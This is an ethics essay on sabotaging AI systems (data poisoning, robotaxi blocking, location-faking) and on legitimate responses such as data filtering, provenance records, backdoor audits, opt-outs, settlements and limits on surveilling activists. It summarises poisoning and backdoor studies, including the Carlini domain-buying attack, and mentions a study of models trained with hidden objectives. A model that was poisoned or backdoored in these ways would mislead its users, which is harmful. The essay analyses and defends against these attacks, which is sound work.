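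**A serious wrong.** *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) describes data poisoning as an approximate response to unequal ownership of data, exploitation of that data and violations of privacy. McKee, Gabriel and colleagues (2023), all at Google DeepMind, present a theory of resistance to AI that draws on the Luddites among others. They argue that resistance can give the people affected by a model more power than its designers' consultations do. On this account, part of the wrong is that people have no say in systems that use their work or make decisions about them.

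One objection is that collecting public pages is not wrong in itself. Tori Noble, writing on Techdirt in June 2026, points out that journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive all depend on crawlers. Noble accepts that AI crawlers can overload websites, but thinks locking up the web would do more harm. This is a good reply to someone who objects to all scraping, but a weaker one to an illustrator whose pictures a forger has used to sell imitations of her style.

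In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change laws or policies. He thought it should mainly target plain violations of basic liberties and equal opportunity, because people find it much harder to agree on whether an economic arrangement is unjust. By this standard, opponents of roadside surveillance have a stronger case than drivers who object to their pay, even if that pay is unjust.

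**Lawful remedies have failed.** Artists can point to opt-outs that came too late, such as OpenAI's form, which let them remove their images only from "future" datasets (Yacura, 2024, *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI*). Lawful pressure from workers inside technology companies also succeeds less often than it once did, according to Abdalla's *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that they can't cancel under pressure from staff.

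Opponents of data centres, by contrast, can't say that lawful remedies have failed. Waging Nonviolence (2026), a site sympathetic to the resistance, cites a report that local campaigns stopped or delayed projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Whether lawful remedies have failed therefore depends on the grievance, and failure in one dispute doesn't excuse sabotage in another. Rawls required only that people have reason to think further appeals would be useless, not that they exhaust every legal option. A lawsuit hasn't failed just because it is slow, although an illustrator may lose her livelihood before it ends.

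**Sabotage is likely to help.** The Swedish writer Andreas Malm makes the best-known recent case for this in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). He argues that the climate movement should damage machines that burn fossil fuels, and that historians play down the militants in successful movements, such as the suffragettes who smashed windows and set fire to buildings. Malm also thinks that militants can help moderates, because governments would rather make a deal with the moderates than with the militants. Abdalla makes a similar case for a "radical flank" among tech workers.

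Militants can also discredit moderates, and Malm's examples can't show how often each happens, because the movements he describes used many tactics at once. His argument also suits fossil fuels better than AI. A car with flat tyres burns no petrol that morning, but a company can restore a damaged model from a copy. Weak evidence of success is a serious problem for any sabotage that puts people at risk, though it matters less when the act costs almost nothing and endangers nobody.

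**The harm is proportionate and falls on those responsible.** Most kinds of AI sabotage have trouble meeting this condition. The Monash researchers are sympathetic to data poisoning, but they warn in *Stuff* that people trust AI too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. The false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies reached people who were only using a search engine. Dellinger blames both the activists who invented the story and the AI, which combined its sources badly.

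The developer's share of the blame doesn't excuse the saboteur. A shop that sells contaminated food without checking it is at fault, but so is whoever contaminated it. Someone who poisons training data is more to blame if she could foresee the harm and chose a form of poison that users would not notice. A developer who collects text without permission and releases a badly tested model deserves blame, but that doesn't justify harming the model's users.

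### Whether saboteurs may act in secret

The Monash researchers quote Rawls's description of civil disobedience as "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system", and they compare data poisoning with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat. But Parks acted openly, and the police arrested her. Rawls thought that openness and a willingness to accept the penalty show respect for the law in general. Secret poisoning involves neither, so it isn't civil disobedience in Rawls's sense, though it may be justified on other grounds.

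Candice Delmas, another philosopher, argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that disobedience can be justified without being civil. People who helped slaves to escape broke the law in secret, and they had good reason not to announce it. Delmas doesn't approve of secrecy for its own sake, and she holds that resisters must still respect other people's basic interests. Her argument supports artists who keep their sabotage secret, because developers could use a list of poisoned pictures to decide which ones to remove. It also supports workers who would lose their jobs if they protested openly.

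People who poison data don't have to keep everything secret. The Chicago researchers published how Nightshade works without listing any poisoned pictures, and a website can warn crawlers that some of its pages are false. But publicly stating their purpose is legally risky, because it would give a prosecutor the evidence needed to prove intent. Vincent and colleagues think that whether people see poisoning as dissidence or sabotage will vary by society and by case. That may be true of public opinion, but a patient who gets false medical advice is harmed just as much whichever way people see it.

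### Three acts compared

Sabotage is easiest to justify when an artist alters her own drawings. Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum's *Obfuscation* (2015) defends people who add misleading information to the data that others collect about them, especially when they lack the power to refuse collection. Brunton and Nissenbaum consider the complaint that this pollutes useful data, but deny that a collector's wish for clean data automatically outweighs the interests of the people the data came from.

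Their reasoning fits Glaze well. The artist is protecting something of her own, and the person most likely to suffer is someone who trains a model to imitate her. Her case is weakest on whether Glaze will work. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness*, an announcement of the LightShed program, concludes that neither Glaze nor Nightshade reliably prevents training. But she doesn't need a high chance of success, since failure hurts hardly anyone except perhaps herself. Nightshade is a little harder to defend because it can spoil related prompts for people who have never copied anybody, although they can usually see that the picture is wrong.

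Publishing false code is harder to justify because the publisher can't control who will rely on it. A hidden error in Poison Fountain's code could harm programmers and the people who use their programs, none of whom scraped anything. An obvious error is easier to justify, but AI developers can also filter it out more easily, so the errors most likely to get past them are also the ones other people are most likely to miss.

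Researchers have been more cautious. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested whether poisoned datasets could mislead AI systems that do scientific research. The researchers kept the datasets off the public internet and behind a password, although this made the experiment less realistic.

Poison Fountain's members could answer that ordinary limits don't apply when humanity's survival is at stake. A large enough danger could justify serious harm, but only if the act had a real chance of reducing the danger, and nobody has shown that scattering bad code has such a chance. If a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe were enough, the same reasoning would permit bombing data centres with people inside.

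Trapping an occupied car is the hardest of the three to justify, because it uses a passenger to put pressure on Waymo over problems she isn't responsible for. This is true even if the protester is right about cameras, jobs or blocked ambulances and is willing to accept arrest. Rawls thought that interfering with other people's liberties obscures a protest's message, and Malm, who defends destroying property, opposes harming people. It makes little difference that the protester doesn't intend to hurt the passenger, because she can't know that.

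Most of this objection no longer applies if the car is empty. A cone on the bonnet does no lasting damage, everyone can see it, and the protesters can stay to explain it and remove it. If the car isn't blocking a fire station exit, the grievance is serious and the authorities have ignored it, this could be civil disobedience much as Rawls understood it.

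## How companies, employers and governments can legitimately respond

A company may defend its systems even against people with a just complaint, because its customers need protection whoever is right in the dispute. But the company often gave rise to the complaint, and it usually has far more power than the artists, drivers or residents who made it. A response to sabotage is easiest to defend if it passes four tests:

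1. It protects people outside the dispute, such as passengers and patients, or at least puts them in no extra danger.
2. It targets what people do, not what they think about AI.
3. It is proportionate to the harm the sabotage has done or could realistically do.
4. It leaves opponents a lawful way to object that has some chance of changing the outcome.

One reason to leave people a way to object is practical. Saboteurs often justify themselves by saying that lawful remedies have failed, and a company or council that closes the remaining ones strengthens that argument. None of the tests for a legitimate response depends on who is right about AI. For example, a developer may owe an illustrator money for using her pictures and still be entitled to keep poisoned images out of its model.

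### Protecting training data

Filtering is the least intrusive response to data poisoning, because a site owner can keep publishing whatever she likes and the developer just doesn't train on it.

Most developers already screen the training data they collect. A program scores each document, for instance on how predictable the text is or how closely it resembles reliable writing, and discards those with low scores. Developers can also run any code they collect to see whether it works. Screening would easily catch the random words used in the 250-document study of backdoors, but is much less likely to catch a false article about vaccines that reads like ordinary medical writing.

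Even a leaky filter can make an attack much harder. If an attack needs 250 documents to get through, and the filter removes a share r of the poisoned ones, the attacker has to plant

250 / (1 − r)

| Share of poisoned documents removed | Documents the attacker has to plant |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

This assumes that the filter is equally likely to miss any of the documents. An attacker who discovers a style that always passes can write all 250 in that style. Forethought therefore suggests that AI companies might restrict information about how their filters work. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what else a filter removes. If it discarded well-argued criticism of AI companies along with the poison, it would be filtering out opinions as well as sabotage.

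Deduplication removes repeated text by computing a short fingerprint for each document and deleting those whose fingerprints match or nearly match. This stops one person from giving a false page more weight by copying it onto a thousand sites. It would do little against Poison Fountain if the project's code really does differ every time.

Developers can also keep provenance records, which log where and when they collected each item and store a fingerprint that would reveal any later change. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have lapsed, so anyone can buy them and swap the pictures. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that for $60 they could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the pictures in either of two large datasets. Checking fingerprints catches swapped pictures,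 but it also rejects pictures that a site has merely resized. It can't detect poison in a picture that an artist treated with Nightshade before the crawler first arrived, but a developer who later discovers the poison can use the records to find everything else from the same source.

In a tentative research note about people trying to seize power through AI, Forethought proposes that companies keep tamper-proof records of all their training data, so that no employee or hacker could add anything unrecorded. It suspects that leading companies don't yet do this and rely on examining the finished model. The threat from protesters alone might not justify the expense, but companies could use the same records to catch both groups.

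Buying data under licence makes a developer less dependent on unknown websites, but it doesn't guarantee that the data is sound. Google and OpenAI both signed agreements in 2024 with Reddit, where members of r/poisonai post invented news. The developer still has to decide which communities to leave out.

Developers can test the finished model for backdoors before release, but they don't know which trigger to look for. If a trigger can be any sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, too many to try. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Microsoft researchers instead looked for traces that backdoors leave inside a model, such as memorised pieces of the poisoned data. Their method needs access to the model's parameters and works best on backdoors that always produce the same output.

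Tests work better when the testers can also search the training data. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could query the model but had no access to its parameters or training data. The hidden goal was not a backdoor, and four teams are a small sample, but the result is another reason to keep good records.

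A developer can also check a model's answers after release. Alber and colleagues, who poisoned a model with false claims about vaccines, built a program that compared its answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Such checks protect patients from accidental errors as well as sabotage, but few subjects have a database that reliable.

### Removing an artist's protection

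Detecting and deleting poisoned pictures passes all four tests. It protects the people who use the model and respects the wishes of artists who don't want their work in the training set. Tools such as LightShed also let a developer remove the perturbation and train on the picture anyway, which is much harder to justify.

The need to protect users from a faulty model doesn't justify cleaning a picture, because deleting it protects them equally well. The only difference is that cleaning lets the developer benefit from using the picture over the artist's objection. If she used Glaze because she had found no other way to refuse, cleaning also takes that away from her. Cleaning a protected picture to train on it is therefore a further wrong, even where a court would allow the training itself.

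The developer's intention matters. Many developers shrink and compress every picture they collect, which may accidentally weaken a perturbation. A developer who does this without looking for protected work hasn't singled anyone out, but one who knows a picture is protected should still leave it out. Researchers who test Glaze by removing its perturbations are helping artists, as long as they don't use the cleaned pictures to imitate anyone.

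### The European duty to guard against poisoning

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these defences compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include software that companies use to hire people, assign them work or judge their performance. Article 15 requires these systems to have, where appropriate, technical measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

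These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Under the EU AI Act, as Lewis Silkin explains, a high-risk system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. It isn't clear how this duty will apply to people who are supposed to supply the data. A hacker is plainly an unauthorised third party, but a court could decide either way about a courier who fakes her location, because she has permission to use the app but not to enter false data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike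 and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these rules and in the corresponding ones for general-purpose models.

A platform might also cite the duty as a reason to watch its workers more closely. But the measures must suit the risks and circumstances, which implies some proportionality. A company doesn't need to read a courier's messages or follow her after work to check whether her reported position is physically possible.

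Most image generators and chatbots are not high-risk systems, so Article 15 would not cover the models that artists and website owners are trying to poison. Since August 2025, however, the Act has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure.

### Opt-outs that crawlers can ignore

Companies can also respond to sabotage by dealing with the complaint behind it. Concessions risk rewarding sabotage and inviting more if a company pays only the people who have damaged its systems. The risk is much smaller if the company offers the same terms to everyone affected, including those who only wrote letters.

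European copyright law already lets artists and writers refuse some copying of their work by AI developers. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (analysing them by computer) unless the rights holder has expressly reserved this use. For work publicly available online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

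Courts can interpret "machine-readable" strictly. A German photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION, the organisation behind the dataset in the Nightshade research, for copying one of his pictures from a photo agency's website. The agency's terms stated in plain English that automated copying was banned. An appeals court in Hamburg ruled against him in December 2025, partly because software in 2021 could not reliably have read such a ban. An artist whose objection is clear to human readers may therefore have failed to opt out.

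Many artists also can't edit the robots.txt file of the site that displays their work, because a gallery or social network runs the site. An artist with her own site controls only the copies there, not the ones fans have posted elsewhere.

Crawlers often ignore the instructions in a site's robots.txt file. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues studied traffic to their own institution's websites. Crawlers obeyed less often as the instructions became stricter, and some kinds, including those used for AI search, rarely checked the file. One institution's traffic can't represent the whole web, but the result supports site owners who say that robots.txt alone isn't enough.

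An opt-out gives artists a lawful way to object only if it works. Developers could make it work better by recognising an artist's refusal wherever copies of a picture appear, publishing which crawlers they run, and letting an independent auditor check their logs. Artists would be better served still by an opt-in system, which requires developers to ask first, but developers would get much less data because most web page owners would never reply.

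### Settlements and licences

The largest payment so far was for piracy, not for training. A federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training of its chatbot Claude on copyrighted books was fair use under copyright law, but that the company had no right to build a library from pirate sites. SFist, a San Francisco news site, reports both the ruling on training and Anthropic's later $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that a judge gave it final approval in July 2026.

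Anthropic's settlement is reasonably proportionate, because the company paid the people whose books it had taken. But it covers only past conduct, and only books with a standard identification number and a timely copyright registration. An illustrator whose portfolio a crawler copied from her website gets nothing. The settlement also doesn't require Anthropic to ask permission before training on books it buys.

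Licences cover future use and can include terms about consent, but large owners of content are best placed to sell them, because negotiating with one stock-photo company costs a developer far less than negotiating with 10,000 illustrators. Collecting societies, which license music on behalf of many composers at once, are a possible model for artists. A society for artists would still have to decide how to divide the money, and it would not satisfy an illustrator who wants no imitations of her style at any price.

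### Reasons and reviews for gig workers

Gig workers complain about secrecy as well as pay. In *Envisioning Alternative Futures for Delivery Work*, Liu, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that platforms can close workers' accounts without giving a clear reason. They propose a shared technical standard, OpenCourier, that would let couriers move their work history between small delivery companies. Operators would have to fill in a field marked "reason" before the software could close an account.

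The idea is sensible and would cost little to implement, but nobody has tested it on a working network. An operator could enter "breach of terms" as the reason every time, whereas a courier needs a reason specific enough to answer and access to someone with the power to reverse the decision.

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further. National governments had until 2 December 2026 to put it into law. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, and must give written reasons for suspending an account or refusing to pay. A human must make any decision to close an account, and the worker can ask for a review. Platforms may not collect data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or any data while they are not working. The directive also requires each country to presume a worker is an employee if the facts show the platform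 controls the work, though the platform can try to prove otherwise.

These rules give drivers a lawful way to challenge a decision, and they limit how far a platform can go to detect location-faking apps. They don't set a minimum rate for a job, so drivers who understand how the app calculates their low pay may still want to game it. In a country that has missed the deadline, a driver generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. The directive doesn't apply in Britain, so it won't help the Uber drivers whose records Binns and colleagues analysed.

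Spain's experience suggests that enforcement matters as much as how a law is worded. A 2021 law presumed that food couriers were employees, but the delivery company Glovo kept using self-employed riders for years despite large fines, and announced a change only in December 2024.

### Dismissal rulings and union agreements

Chinese law offers office workers some protection against losing their jobs to AI. An employer can dismiss someone if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, arbitrators ruled for a dismissed employee who had collected map data, deciding that the company's switch to AI was not such a change because the company had chosen it. Caixin Global reports that Chinese courts have begun to rule that AI upgrades don't automatically justify changing someone's employment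 without their agreement.

These rulings address dismissal but not the copying of a worker's skills. Li Yao, a former video editor, discovered after resigning that her old employer was using a clone of her voice in advertisements. According to Caixin Global, she spends her evenings searching for and reporting the videos, but new ones quickly replace those that the platforms delete. Chinese law protects a recognisable voice and allows employers to collect only the personal data they need to manage staff. But it is extremely hard to prove that a company trained a model on a particular person's data.

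Some Chinese experts want workers to receive "data dividends", a share of the value a company gains from their extracted skills. This would give workers a reason to write good skill files, but the company would have to measure how much each file contributed, which is difficult when an agent draws on several people's knowledge. A fixed payment and a guarantee of continued employment would be simpler.

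Unions have won clearer terms on AI. After a strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won an agreement that film and television companies can't require writers to use AI and must tell them if any material they are given was produced by AI. Video-game actors ended a strike of nearly a year in 2025 with an agreement that companies need their consent to create digital replicas of them. Actors can also withdraw their consent to new material during a strike, which prevents companies from using their replicas to replace them.

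Such agreements leave workers free to object and give employers a promise of cooperation in return. But they cover people who have a strong union and can credibly threaten to stop work. Freelance illustrators have neither advantage, and American competition law may prevent many gig workers from bargaining together.

Staff at AI companies also have complaints. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that regulation alone won't be enough because governments have an incentive to rely on powerful technology companies instead of restraining them. She wants AI researchers and engineers to help design tools and practices for examining how their work is used and, if necessary, resisting it. Nobody has tried this proposal, but it is relevant to Poison Fountain, whose members reportedly work for major AI companies. Engineers who can raise concerns without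 losing their jobs have less reason to secretly poison their employers' data.

### Local consent

Residents are more likely to accept a data centre or a camera if they had a real say before it arrived. In many American cities, they can stop a data centre through zoning. Californians have much less say over robotaxis, because state agencies issue the permits and cities can't veto them. Safe Street Rebel used traffic cones to protest a decision that San Francisco's government had opposed but could not prevent.

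A local vote won't satisfy everyone. Oakland passed a law in 2018 that requires the city council to approve surveillance technology before the police acquire it, yet people there have thrown paint on Flock cameras. Still, opponents who lose a fair vote have a weaker case for sabotage than those who never got to vote. But if residents have a veto, each town might refuse a data centre or transmission line that the region needs, and robotaxis that crash less than human drivers would reach fewer people.

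### Whether concessions reduce sabotage

No published study shows that an opt-out, a settlement, a new labour law or a union agreement has reduced sabotage of AI systems. The best evidence that concessions can work comes from Nottinghamshire, where attacks eased in 1811 when hosiers agreed to better prices and resumed when the agreement broke down.

Sabotage followed two recent concessions, but neither addressed the saboteurs' complaints, so they are a poor test of whether a concession that did would work. Chinese office workers began to share tools for stripping the useful content from skill files a few months after the Beijing ruling, which hadn't stopped employers from demanding those files. Poison Fountain started soon after Anthropic agreed to pay authors, but its members never asked for money.

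The Platform Work Directive may allow researchers to test properly whether fairer treatment reduces sabotage. If some countries apply it later than others, researchers could compare how often drivers in the earlier and later countries fake their locations before and after the change. They would need the platforms' data, and would have to account for the possibility that drivers had become better at hiding it. Until someone does this, the main argument for fair pay and working opt-outs is that they are fair.

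### Prosecution and dismissal

Someone who smashes an occupied robotaxi or burns a building should expect to be prosecuted. Other people need protection from such acts, and a court gives the accused a chance to respond to the charge. The charge should reflect the danger to people as well as the cost of repairs, which didn't happen in Sherman Watson's case. It shouldn't be more serious because the accused dislikes AI.

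Police go too far when they treat a difficult speaker as a security threat. They arrested Pablo Payan at a meeting about an Amazon data centre when there was no evident danger to anyone. The arrest also closed the lawful route that opponents of data centres have used most successfully. A blanket ban on a demonstration, like the one in Amsterdam, needs strong evidence that the organisers plan serious damage, and the authorities should offer another time or place.

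Employers should similarly distinguish refusal from deceit. An employee who falsifies performance figures has misled colleagues who rely on them, and dismissal may be fair after a proper hearing. Some executives in Writer's survey planned to lay off people who can't or won't use AI, which is a much broader threat. Some of those employees may have good reasons for not using a tool, such as that it leaks client data. If an employer punishes open refusal as severely as secret sabotage, it gives employees a reason to keep quiet and sabotage the tool instead.

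### Tracking activists

In September 2026, Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists and predict incidents. Other outlets quickly repeated the story, including Cybernews in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026).

The evidence comes mainly from job advertisements and a 2025 podcast. One advertisement sought an analyst to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats including terrorism, crime and activism. On the podcast, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, described an executive's visit to a large city. Samdesk, which sells alerts about emerging risks, warned Anthropic about an hour ahead that organisers had brought a protest forward. The security team changed the executive's route and used the hotel's service entrance. Another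 Anthropic security manager said the goal was "proactive and predictive and preventative" management of threats.

Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. Ulaş (2026) writes in a Turkish news report, *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle*, that the company rejects the claims. Anthropic had told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early.

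The word "system" may suggest more than the evidence supports. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) points out that nothing in the podcast shows Anthropic can predict who will commit a crime, or that it investigated anyone at the protest. Anthropic forbids customers from using its products for predictive policing, and there is no evidence that it used Claude to follow the protest.

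Anthropic has good reason to worry about violence. In April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house. Five days later, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by The Currency, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". He said he wanted to warn someone, and nobody was hurt. The Journal also found that Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to the police. This suggests that tracking sometimes identifies the right people, though it doesn't show how many harmless people are also tracked.

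Companies can also wait too long to report a threat. Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user but decided not to tell the police, because the case did not meet its threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attack was unrelated to opposition to AI, and the local police already knew of other worrying behaviour, so a report might not have prevented it. Still, a company that sees a specific threat shouldn't wait until an attack is imminent to report it.

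The civil-liberties objection is that the same staff may collect information about people who have threatened nobody. Most activism is lawful, and people may stay away from a protest if they think the company will record their names. The staff could even monitor Anthropic's own security guards, who voted to authorise a strike over pay shortly before Boguslaw's article appeared.

Another Anthropic job advertisement, *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, makes the company's position look somewhat better. It also lists activism among the threats to track, but the role concerns general conditions, such as the risks of travelling to a particular city. A separate team assesses individuals and groups who might endanger staff. Anticipating a protest is different from keeping a file on each protester. The analyst job that Boguslaw found is harder to explain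 this way, because it included investigating specific "actors".

Reporting people to the police raises a different problem. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* recounts a 2025 case, first reported by The San Francisco Standard, in which a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic told the police that he was going to kill everyone at the company, but refused to give them the messages. The police did not arrest him, and he later said he had been joking.

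Anthropic was right to report the man. Threatening to shoot a named person is an act, whatever the speaker thinks of AI, and the company couldn't have known that he was joking. Withholding the messages is harder to defend. The company may have wanted to protect its users' privacy, but the police had to judge the man on its summary, and he could not easily have answered an accusation based on messages nobody would show him. American law allows a company to disclose messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, and Anthropic could have handed over only the threatening ones.

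Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has some sympathy for AI companies deciding whether to report people to the police, because they could be liable if they stay silent and a crime follows. He expects that as the companies become more hated, they will feel more pressure to report people who should never have come to police attention. A false report does the companies little harm, but it may bring armed officers to the door of the person they name.

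Boguslaw reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has urged the Trump administration to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. The designation might help protect data centres, which hospitals and banks also depend on, from attack. But Boguslaw fears that it would also give AI companies more access to federal intelligence and more influence over whom the government regards as a threat, so that peaceful opponents of data centres might be labelled extremists.

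A company can protect its staff without treating dissent as a threat. Its list of security risks could name the specific acts it fears, such as threats, break-ins and arson, instead of "activism". It could read public announcements to learn where a protest will be. It could open a file on a person only after a specific threat or attempted intrusion, and delete the file if the concern proves unfounded. Someone outside the security team should review the files regularly, because people who don't know the company has a file on them can't ask for it to be deleted.
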